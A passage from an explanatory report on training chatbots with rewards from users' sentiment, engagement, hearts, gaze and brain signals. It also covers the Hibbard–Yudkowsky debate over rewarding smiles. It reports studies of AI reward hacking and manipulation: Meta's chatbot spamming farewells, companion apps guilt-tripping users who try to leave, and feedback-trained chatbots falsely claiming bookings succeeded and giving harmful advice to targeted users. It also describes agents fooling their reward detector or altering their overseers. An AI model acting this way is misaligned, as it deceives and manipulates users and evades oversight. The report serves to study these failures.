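- **Laughter:** The software counted how often "ha" appeared in the user's answer. Taken literally, this rule would also find a laugh in "what" and "that", and the researchers don't mention excluding such words.
- **Similarity:** The chatbot earned more when its reply was close in meaning to the user's message.
- **Questions:** A reply earned half a point for a word such as "how" or "why" and another half for a question mark.

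The last reward depends only on what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot can get it even if the user is not pleased. The main experiment summed all the rewards with roughly equal weights.

### Staying close to ordinary language

The chatbots learned from stored conversations and could not try out new replies during training. Jaques and colleagues wanted to test each one before the public used it, partly because users sometimes teach chatbots to be abusive. But a chatbot that learns from a fixed set of data tends to pick words whose reward it has overestimated. At each step, it estimates how much future reward each of 20,000 possible words would bring. Many of these estimates are little more than guesses, because the word never appeared in that position in the data, and the highest estimate is often the one with the largest error. Because the chatbot isn't talking to people during training,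 it can't use the word, get a puzzled answer and correct the estimate.

The researchers' main remedy was KL control, which penalises the chatbot for moving away from the language model it started as. Let τ be a sequence of words, p(τ) the probability that the starting model would produce it, and q(τ) the probability under the model in training. Training maximises

E[r(τ)] / c − D(q‖p)

where E[r(τ)] is the expected reward and c sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

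D(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) (ln q(τ) − ln p(τ))

The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly if the new model often writes something the starting model would almost never write. Penalising it amounts to adding ln p(a|s) − ln π(a|s) to the reward divided by c for each word a, where s is the conversation so far and p and π are the probabilities given by the starting model and the new model. The first term favours words to which the starting model gives high probability. The second favours variety, since it lowers the relative value of any word that the new model chooses nearly every time.

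Suppose the starting model continues "I'm so" with "happy" 20% of the time, and "happy" earns a reward of 2 while every other word earns nothing. If only this word choice mattered, the best policy would multiply each word's original probability by e^(reward/c), then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With c = 2, the study's value, "happy" would rise from 20% to about 40%. If a nonsensical word with an original probability of one in a million earned the reward instead, it would still appear fewer than three times in a million. Without the penalty, the chatbot would always choose the rewarded word in either case.

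In the experiment, a chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question in every turn and used all 30 words it was allowed, producing questions such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite, cheerful and supportive, presumably because such replies had drawn friendly answers in the data.

One conversation with the unpenalised chatbot also shows how weak a signal written sentiment can be. The chatbot gave a garbled reply that praised the user for no apparent reason, and the user thanked it. The sentiment reward would probably have counted this in the chatbot's favour, even though the user may only have been polite.

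### Sentiment, laughter and votes compared

Jaques and colleagues trained a separate chatbot on each reward, all with the KL penalty, to find out which signals were worth learning from. They also trained one on up and down votes, which users could give to any reply. Crowd workers talked to each chatbot for at least three turns and rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table shows the sum of the five ratings, out of a maximum of 35.

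| Reward | Total rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 15.40 | ±1.49 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | ±1.63 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | ±1.44 |
| Sentiment that improves | 13.60 | ±1.63 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | ±1.84 |
| Votes | 13.00 | ±1.65 |
| Laughter | 12.98 | ±1.60 |
| Similarity | 12.43 | ±1.75 |

The researchers conclude that implicit signals such as sentiment scale better than votes for learning preferences. In the doctoral thesis *Social and affective machine learning*, Jaques (2020) goes further and argues that learning from affective signals is more effective than relying on manual labels.

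The ratings support this only weakly. The margins are so wide that the range for sentiment overlaps with those for votes and laughter, and the second-best chatbot learned from its own question marks rather than from any reaction. Votes were also at a disadvantage because few people voted, even though the instructions asked them to. The experiment therefore shows that a scarce signal is hard to learn from, but not that votes are a worse guide to what someone wants than cheerful messages.

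Laughter was also extremely rare, even in the ten best conversations with each kind of chatbot, and only chatbots with the KL penalty drew any. The chatbot trained on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of them all. It came a close second for empathy but last for relatedness, which means that its replies had the least to do with what the user had written.

Jaques and colleagues report their most important comparison, between the trained chatbots and the model they started from, in a footnote. Training increased users' positive reactions but not their ratings of quality. The researchers think their rewards left out part of what makes a conversation good. Users gave all the chatbots low ratings, and the sentiment-trained one averaged 2.47 out of 7 for quality.

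In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with 46,061 exchanges. This time they removed profanities, one-character answers and invalid messages before training, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn from people abusing it. Eighty crowd workers talked to each new chatbot for at least six turns. The method again did better than existing ways of learning from stored data.

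### Keeping people talking

In 2023, Chai Research tried something similar on a far larger scale, using signals of usage instead of emotion. People use its app to talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an attempt to make these chatbots "highly engaging", meaning that people would talk for longer and come back more often.

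The researchers started with a language model trained on novels, because training it on ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on up to 24 million replies from the app. In the main version of the reward model, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least one or two more messages, and as bad otherwise. If a conversation had ten replies and the rule required two more messages, the first eight would be good and the last two bad.

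The main chatbot, which was left unchanged, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way is quicker than retraining the chatbot, and developers can switch it off at once, but it is limited to replies the chatbot would already write.

Under this rule, the last replies get all of the blame for the end of the conversation, though people also stop because their bus has arrived or they have heard what they wanted to know. Jaques and colleagues had instead given the last replies most of the credit. Their length reward for turn n of an N-turn conversation was N × 0.5^(N − n), so in a ten-turn conversation the ninth turn earned 5 points and the first about 0.02. Neither rule uses any evidence about why the person left.

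Chai's method achieved its aim of lengthening conversations. The company reports that conversations were up to 70% longer among users who had the reward model than among those who didn't. More data steadily increased conversation length, as did more candidate replies, with eight instead of four adding another 6.9%. But conversation length also depended on factors unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. Adding an artificial two-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 6%.

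A 30-day test shows that even two measures of usage can disagree. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different, and measured the change relative to having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
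| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points either way, so the first two results do differ. Avoiding replies that people rejected raised retention more than twice as much as trying to keep them talking, although it hardly lengthened their conversations. People who press a button for a different reply are judging the one they got, which may be why this signal was the better guide. The paper's summary attributes the 30% gain in retention to conversations up to 70% longer, but in this test they were only 17% longer.

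Star ratings were little use for lengthening conversations. 84% of users' ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. Models that predicted ratings of at least two stars, or at least three, did somewhat better, probably because they steered the chatbot away from its worst replies.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer and return because they enjoy themselves, but they didn't ask users whether they were glad of the extra time. A user who stayed up until two in the morning talking to a fictional boyfriend and regretted it the next day would count as a success on every measure in the table. The paper is also unfinished, with the letter X in place of some results.

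### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta used as feedback the hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues chose this reaction over others partly because it was correlated with users returning. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher. This does not show that hearts measure how much a reply helped, because people who already like a product may both give hearts and come back to it.

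The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether each would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted replies in the training data to 10%. Given a random pair of replies, one with a heart and one without, the model picked the hearted one about 85% of the time. It was also good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from users.

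It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because few people send a heart to a chatbot after it refuses a request. Removing unsafe examples from the training data made little difference, so the team used a separate safety reward to correct this.

Meta then trained three versions of a large language model. The reward for each version included helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, both scored by separate reward models that had learned from paid annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A KL penalty, like the one in the 2019 study, kept all three versions close to the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and counted hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

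| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 19%, and the true range could be wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent several. The larger gain is much more certain, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

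Han and colleagues measured a 16% drop in the helpfulness score for the version that gained 28%, and more safety violations for both versions trained on hearts, although they state in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. Elsewhere they accept that some such trade-off seems unavoidable. They consider the lighter version the better balance because it lost less helpfulness.

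The chatbot's tone changed most. Its replies became bubblier and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but the training changed the tone of replies to everyone, including people who had asked for help with a spreadsheet and would never send a heart. At the higher weight, only about 280 more replies per million received one.

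The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot therefore produced farewells whether or not anyone was leaving, which is a form of reward hacking. The version that put the most weight on hearts overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did so again after each further line. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

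The developers at Chai had the opposite incentive, since a goodbye ends the conversation. Even if the two companies had trained the same model on the same users, Chai's chatbot could have learned to prolong conversations and the other company's to end them early.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for its predicted heart reactions only if it is already helpful enough, instead of adding the two scores together. When the scores are added, a useless farewell can still score well if it is very likely to get a heart. With a minimum level of helpfulness, a farewell could still be rewarded when the user is about to leave, but not when the user has just said hello.

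They describe hearts as implicit feedback because nobody gave the users guidelines or asked them to rate anything. In this report's terms, a heart is explicit, because the user has to press and hold the reply and then choose the heart. Unlike an involuntary smile, a heart needs no detector, so the software can't mistake something else for one. But users decide whether to send it, so hearts come from the few people who like sending them, at moments when a heart seems polite. A camera would pick up smiles during many more replies, but using them would bring all the problems of interpreting faces.

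### Mouse movements and gaze

Like smiles, mouse movements are rarely meant to tell a chatbot anything. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, mouse and gaze data helped predict which answer crowd workers preferred, raising accuracy from about 55% to 64%.

The model was right 62.7% of the time without the gaze data and 60.9% without the mouse data, so the mouse data contributed more. The mouse is useful mainly because users have to scroll through long answers. People who like an answer tend to read further into it and spend more time there, moving the mouse as they read. Short answers fit on the screen, so the mouse often sits idle while the eyes move, and the model relied more on gaze.

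The 64% accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 60.7%. The workers had also agreed to judge the answers and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so they probably read more carefully than someone looking up a recipe.

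Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the standard method minimises

−ln σ(β[(ln π(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻)) − (ln π₀(y⁺) − ln π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The frozen copy does a similar job to the KL penalty, because the formula rewards only changes relative to it, and less and less as they grow. The researchers' variant also gave more weight to pairs where the predicted preference was clear.

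An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training. Training on preferences predicted from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, while training on those predicted with mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze to the mouse data cut the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate. The researchers suspect that the models learned from noise in the webcam's estimates of where people were looking.

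Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. The comparison is uneven, which weakens it as evidence for implicit feedback. The stated preferences came without a measure of confidence, so the researchers had to train on them with a different version of the method. The model that made the predictions from mouse data had itself been trained on stated preferences.

People also rated a sample covering 30 prompts and one of the eight models. They preferred the trained model when its training preferences came from mouse and gaze data, but preferred the untrained model when those preferences came from text alone. The raters agreed only weakly with each other, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.35, so 30 prompts provide only limited evidence.

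This reward model needs a record of how someone moved their mouse over a reply, so developers would have to show each new batch of answers to real people before training on them. A reward model like Meta's can score a reply that nobody has seen yet, because it works from the text.

### Brain signals in conversation

Brain signals might reveal reactions that don't show in a user's face, voice or mouse movements. The earlier experiment with a simulated robot arm relied on responses to visible mistakes, recorded under controlled conditions. In conversation, it is much harder to tell when a mistake happened. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tested whether software trained on simple laboratory tasks would still work when people talked to an AI. They used EEG, which records the brain's electrical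 activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Only four men took part, two in each half of the study. In the first half, on mental workload, the software was trained on each man's brain activity as he alternated between doing subtraction and relaxing. It could tell the two apart 68% of the time for one man and 81% for the other. Both men then did a spelling contest run by a voice assistant, with ten words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". The first man's estimated workload rose steadily. The second man's rose until about the seventh word and then fell, perhaps because he had given up, and his overall trend was not statistically significant. Since the words got harder as the contest went on, the rise could also partly reflect tiredness or the passing of time.

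The second half concerned what the researchers call agreement. Participants watched a cursor jump around a grid and judged whether each jump went towards a target. The software distinguished good jumps from bad ones 67% of the time for one man and 64% for the other. The two men then listened to an AI voice complete sentences in more or less expected ways, such as a character tasting "mold" in her soup. The software's output fluctuated throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the important words, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

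They suggest that the software needs to be told which moments matter, and that disliking a cursor's move may not resemble being surprised by a word. People can also be surprised without disagreeing, as when they hear the punchline of a good joke or a helpful suggestion that hadn't occurred to them. An assistant trained to avoid surprising people would learn to avoid such jokes and suggestions.

Mihić Zidar and colleagues ran a first test of whether these signals persist in conversation, but did not train an AI on any of them. On the evidence so far, the signals of agreement probably do not persist.

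### What voice assistants do with tone

A voice assistant can adapt to a caller's frustrated tone by answering more calmly, without any lasting change to the model. Its developers can also train the model on the caller's tone, so that whatever caused the frustration becomes less likely in future conversations. An assistant that only adapts may soothe the caller skilfully but keep making the same mistake.

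Some commercial products already adapt to their users' emotions. The American startup Hume AI sells a voice assistant called EVI. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini diventerà più umano*, an Italian news report, EVI's third version speaks more slowly and calmly to someone who sounds stressed, and answers an enthusiastic user with more energy. Inworld, another startup, makes a speech system called Realtime TTS-2 that infers the speaker's emotional state from tone, pace and pitch. Mediafax's *Siri rămâne în urmă*, citing Business Insider, reports that the system keeps a running estimate of the "user state" and adjusts its delivery to match. When Inworld's chief executive told it a deliberately inappropriate joke in a demonstration, it sounded slightly amused and politely disapproving.

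第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026) reports that several exhibitors at a Chinese AI conference in July 2026 showed similar features. One company's AI tutor adjusts the wording and pace of a lesson to the student's apparent emotional state. The reporter also found that noise in the hall made the products' readings of emotion less stable and accurate. All of these accounts describe demonstrations and product features, so they show that the assistants change their manner but not that users benefit.

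Hume AI promises on its undated product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In a blog post quoted by CDO Magazine, the company's founder, Alan Cowen, argues more broadly that ratings and instructions from people are superficial and prone to error, and that an AI should instead learn "directly from proxies of human happiness". He says it could then work out what people prefer and update this knowledge with everyone it talks to.

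This is the most ambitious form of learning from affective signals, but the product page gives neither a method nor results. Other descriptions of the product could refer to something more modest. Cowen told Marketplace (2024) that EVI "learns from you over time", which could mean that it remembers things about each user. The same report lists podcasts, other media and recordings of psychological experiments as EVI's training material. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, says that Hume's "reinforcement learning from human expression" refines the output towards the qualities people prefer in a voice. Hume could do that by asking listeners which of two voices they like better, without using anyone's reactions during a conversation.

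In January 2026, Google DeepMind hired Hume AI's chief executive, Cowen, and seven of its engineers, and licensed the startup's technology. Punto Informatico reports that Google wants to give its Gemini models emotional intelligence, but this doesn't reveal what Gemini will learn from. Hume AI now describes itself as a supplier of data and evaluation for other companies' voice systems. It still holds that algorithms should be guided by people's emotions in order to serve their preferences, a principle it traces to the philosopher David Hume.

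### Rewards from AI judges

Published research on training voice assistants often uses another AI's judgments in place of users' reactions. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 165,700 pairs of better and worse replies from recorded phone calls between people. A language model judged which replies made more sense in context, and other software scored how natural and intelligible they sounded.

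About 21,600 of the pairs concerned emotion. For these, the system spoke the same words in up to ten ways, and software compared the emotional tone of each version with that of the person who had replied in the original call. The closest match became the preferred version. Nobody heard the system's replies and reacted to them, so the system learned to sound like the person on the recording, even if that person had been curt with the caller.

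In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for speech on pairs they had labelled in advance. They always counted a recording of a human conversation as better than a synthetic version of the same words, and a script rewritten in a casual style as better than the formal original. On the first kind of pair, their judge agreed with the labels 97% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can recognise natural speech very well. The labels don't measure whether a particular user would prefer a chatty answer or a formal one, and someone calling about a funeral might not want a chatty one.

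Like Meta's reward model, AI judges are convenient because they can score a reply before anyone has heard it, and can score thousands an hour. Developers can also use them on real conversations. Arora and colleagues describe a voice system already in use whose developers transcribed users' conversations with it, then had a language model judge which replies were better. Because the judge worked from transcripts, it could not have distinguished a user who sighed "fine" from one who said it brightly.

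## What goes wrong when expressed emotion becomes the goal

An agent rewarded for its owner's smiles gains from causing meaningless ones, whereas an agent that treats smiles as evidence of what its owner wants does not. The more capable the rewarded agent is, the more ways it has to cause them. Two researchers began arguing about this problem in 2003, before any machine could do this. Since then, chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users have learned to lie to them, and OpenAI has had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. Most of this evidence comes from typed messages and button presses, so it is less certain how far it applies to faces and laughter.

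### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2001, Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed rewarding machines for human happiness as an alternative to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in any law. He wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned permanently into more intelligent machines, as the values that guide their learning. He warned against simply maximising average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the example of a mother who gives most attention to the child who needs it most.

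Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researched the risks of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a machine whose goal was expressed emotion could meet its goal with a drug he called "euphoride" or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins.

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent machine would consider the long-term effects of its actions. He argued that it would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, enough food and freedom, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness and drug addiction. As an example, he said that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but nothing he knows about the world would lead him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would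 count against any values defined by something observable, not just the ones Hibbard proposed.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed the argument in 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of a technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a machine built on that proposal would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard replied that a machine this advanced would recognise expressions better than people do. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) went further, calling the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

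The mannequins and the drug raise separate questions. Counting mannequins as happy people would be a classification error, but a machine that drugged everyone might be classifying them correctly, because the drugged people might really be happy.

### Would a capable machine misclassify smiles?

Yudkowsky's main reply is that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way someone wants. A machine could see every difference between a human face and a molecular smiley and still put both in the category that earns reward. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, gives the argument in full:

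1. Any set of examples fits many different rules. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to the power of that number.
2. The examples alone don't determine which rule a machine learns. That also depends on how it learns.
3. What people count as a smile depends partly on why they are asking. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but nobody would want a powerful AI to produce more Mona Lisas in place of happy people.
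4. A very powerful machine would meet, or could make, things unlike any of its training examples.
5. It may therefore count some of them as smiles when its designers would not.

He illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's. All the researchers' pictures of tanks came from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. A larger network could have made the same mistake, since looking for clouds sorted the researchers' photographs as well as looking for tanks did.

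Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, doubts that designers could correct such errors in time. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has any to label as wrong. Once it can make them, people's frowns would count for little against so many smileys.

By 2004, Hibbard had given up the idea of keeping the machine's recognition of happiness permanently fixed. He proposed two learning processes that would run side by side. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would treat people's agreement with its judgements as a sign that it was right. The other would learn how to act, with happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky thought that this only moved the problem, because the machine could now build tiny loudspeakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

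The large number of possible rules does not prove that software will learn the wrong one. The number is just as large for photographs of cats, and software still learns to recognise cats well. Hibbard was also right that machines would become good at making such distinctions. A current chatbot can easily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person.

The agent's understanding is separate from the detector that supplies its reward. If engineers train a smile detector and then leave it alone, it does not improve as the agent does, and the agent only gets better at finding the detector's mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's possible actions would wrongly get the top score. If the agent considers ten random options, there is a 0.1% chance that they include one of those actions. If it searches through 100,000, it should find about ten. A detector that is accurate enough for a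 weak agent could therefore be a bad source of reward for a strong one.

### Would a perfect classifier be a safe goal?

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that the machine would be dangerous even if it classified every expression exactly as Hibbard would. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was strong enough, it could fix their faces in permanent smiles.

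Hibbard answered in 2003 that an intelligent machine would understand what makes people happy in the long run, but this only partly meets the objection. Such a machine would avoid a drug that made people smile today and suffer next year, but it would have no reason to avoid one that kept them smiling for life. A better understanding of the world helps an agent predict what will raise its reward, but it doesn't change what the reward measures.

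Hibbard later accepted much of the criticism. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he writes that his 2001 proposal might lead AI agents to alter people so that they express more happiness. One of his illustrations shows an agent that first helps someone and then operates on their brain, so that it gets its reward whether or not it helps.

Hibbard's remedy is to let people as they are now judge the future. Let u(p, f) be the value, from 0 to 1, that person p gives to a possible future f. A simple design would maximise u(p in f, f), the rating the person would give once they were living in that future. Hibbard replaces it with u(p now, f). Suppose surgery would leave someone permanently delighted. They would rate their life at 1 after the operation, but beforehand they rate that prospect at 0.05. They rate an ordinary good life at 0.8 both now and later. An agent with the simple design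 would operate, since 1 is more than 0.8, but one with Hibbard's design would not, since 0.05 is less than 0.8.

The agent would get these ratings by questioning a detailed simulation of each person. It would then combine them so that raising a low rating counted for more than raising a high one. Anyone who died would count as 0, which removes the incentive to kill unhappy people. Unlike in the original proposal, the agent would rely on explicit judgements from simulated people instead of learning from smiles.

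Hibbard describes the design as intrusive, and it would need an accurate model of everyone alive. It would also have to relearn people's values regularly, since he thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines served values that people had outgrown. The agent would have no incentive to change anyone's values, but if it changed them by accident, the next update would treat the new values as the person's own.

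### Loosemore's criticism

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) argues that the smiley scenario makes no sense. He says a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning could go wrong. If its programmers protested that they had never wanted a galaxy of smileys, it should take the protest as evidence of an error. Loosemore criticizes people who expect the machine to carry on anyway for assuming that it would treat its own conclusions as infallible.

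Loosemore suggests adding code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that must get permission before acting would rewire anyone's brain before asking. In a longer version of the essay, he argues that it would do this only if its designers had ranked efficiency above the check, which they don't need to do.

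*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argues in reply that a machine could accept that its beliefs might be wrong and still have no reason to doubt its goal. A robot rewarded for smiles could agree that its owner would rather have a clean kitchen, but this wouldn't change its behaviour because its reward doesn't depend on the owner's preferences.

Loosemore's argument works better against the claim that disaster is inevitable than as a defence of rewarding smiles. A reliable check might well prevent the disaster, but it would still have to be built. He also blames the danger on machines that reason by explicit logic. He expects systems more like neural networks to be more sensible because they weigh many considerations at once, but the chatbots that have since learned to flatter and deceive people are neural networks.

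### Four ways for smiles to mislead

Suppose that a household robot's reward is the number of smiles its camera detects. It could raise that number without doing what its owner wants in several ways:

- **Fooling the detector:** The robot holds a photograph of its smiling owner in front of the camera.
- **Producing the expression without the feeling:** It keeps asking its owner to say "cheese".
- **Producing the feeling without serving the preference:** It tells its owner that it has paid the electricity bill, when it hasn't. The owner is sincerely pleased.
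- **Changing the person:** It gradually becomes its owner's only company, so that they beam whenever it enters the room.

Better software could prevent the trick with the photograph, but not the lie about the electricity bill.

### Fooling the detector

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes an extreme case that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations before it receives them. A reinforcement learning agent can use the box to see the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while its average reward without the box is below 1 because the world is seldom perfect. The agent will therefore use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists.

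Hibbard proposes calculating the agent's reward from its model of the world instead of from its latest observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Since he cares about the dogs and not about what he sees, he would gain nothing by watching a film of happy dogs. An agent that cared about its owner in this way would have no use for the photograph. Hibbard shows that the idea works in two simple examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

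Agents trained on real faces have had little chance to try anything like this, because they could only choose moves in a taxi game or jokes from a list. It is easier to see how it could happen with text. If the laughter counter that Jaques and colleagues used did count the "ha" in "what" as laughter, their chatbot could have earned reward by confusing people into typing "what?"

### Getting a reaction that people don't enjoy

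De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that people can talk to a chatbot for longer without enjoying it. Companies often take it as a good sign when people keep talking. The researchers studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye, which happened in between 11% and 23% of the conversations in three collections of real chats.

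Researchers tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret, and others described grabbing the user's arm. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and never did this.

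An experiment with 1,161 American adults then tested whether the pressure works. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then had to send a farewell. The companion answered with one of six scripted replies, and the person could then leave or keep talking.

| The companion's reply | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
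| Says there is one more thing to tell them | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs their arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Asks whether they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Begs them not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly goodbye did. Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of a secret worked, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the continued conversations. About 75% of people had repeated that they wanted to leave, about 43% had answered politely, and some had comforted the chatbot as they left.

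An agent rewarded for continued conversation would learn from these reactions to always say something more. It would not learn that people were annoyed or that, as a further experiment found, the tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app.

The study doesn't show that the apps learned these tactics from their users' reactions. The language models behind them may instead be imitating clingy characters from fiction. Chai had the lowest share of the five apps, although its developers had chosen replies to keep people talking. People in the experiment had also only just met their companion, and someone who has talked to the same one for a year may feel guilt that these participants did not.

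Social media offers a parallel on a much larger scale. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for people, largely by predicting what they would react to, with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm showed them more posts that expressed anger, and more that were hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked, and said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

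### Pleasing people without helping them

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbots' replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbots on the rated replies.

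In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who were tempted to take drugs, steal or become violent. These users gave good ratings when it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

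Few real people would reward a therapist for harmful advice. The researchers therefore made most of the simulated users sensible and left a small minority who would approve of it. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while advising everyone else appropriately. This makes the problem harder to find, because a developer who checked a hundred random conversations might see only one or two bad ones.

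These results also bear on Hibbard's claim that an intelligent machine would not make such a stupid mistake. When the researchers let one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training on ratings changed how the chatbot applied the distinction between harm and help, so it could make this mistake even if it hadn't confused the two before training.

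Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data often reduced the harm but did not remove it. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect any change.

The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what a chatbot learns from exploitable ratings, but not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues reply that even very few exploitable users would be enough.

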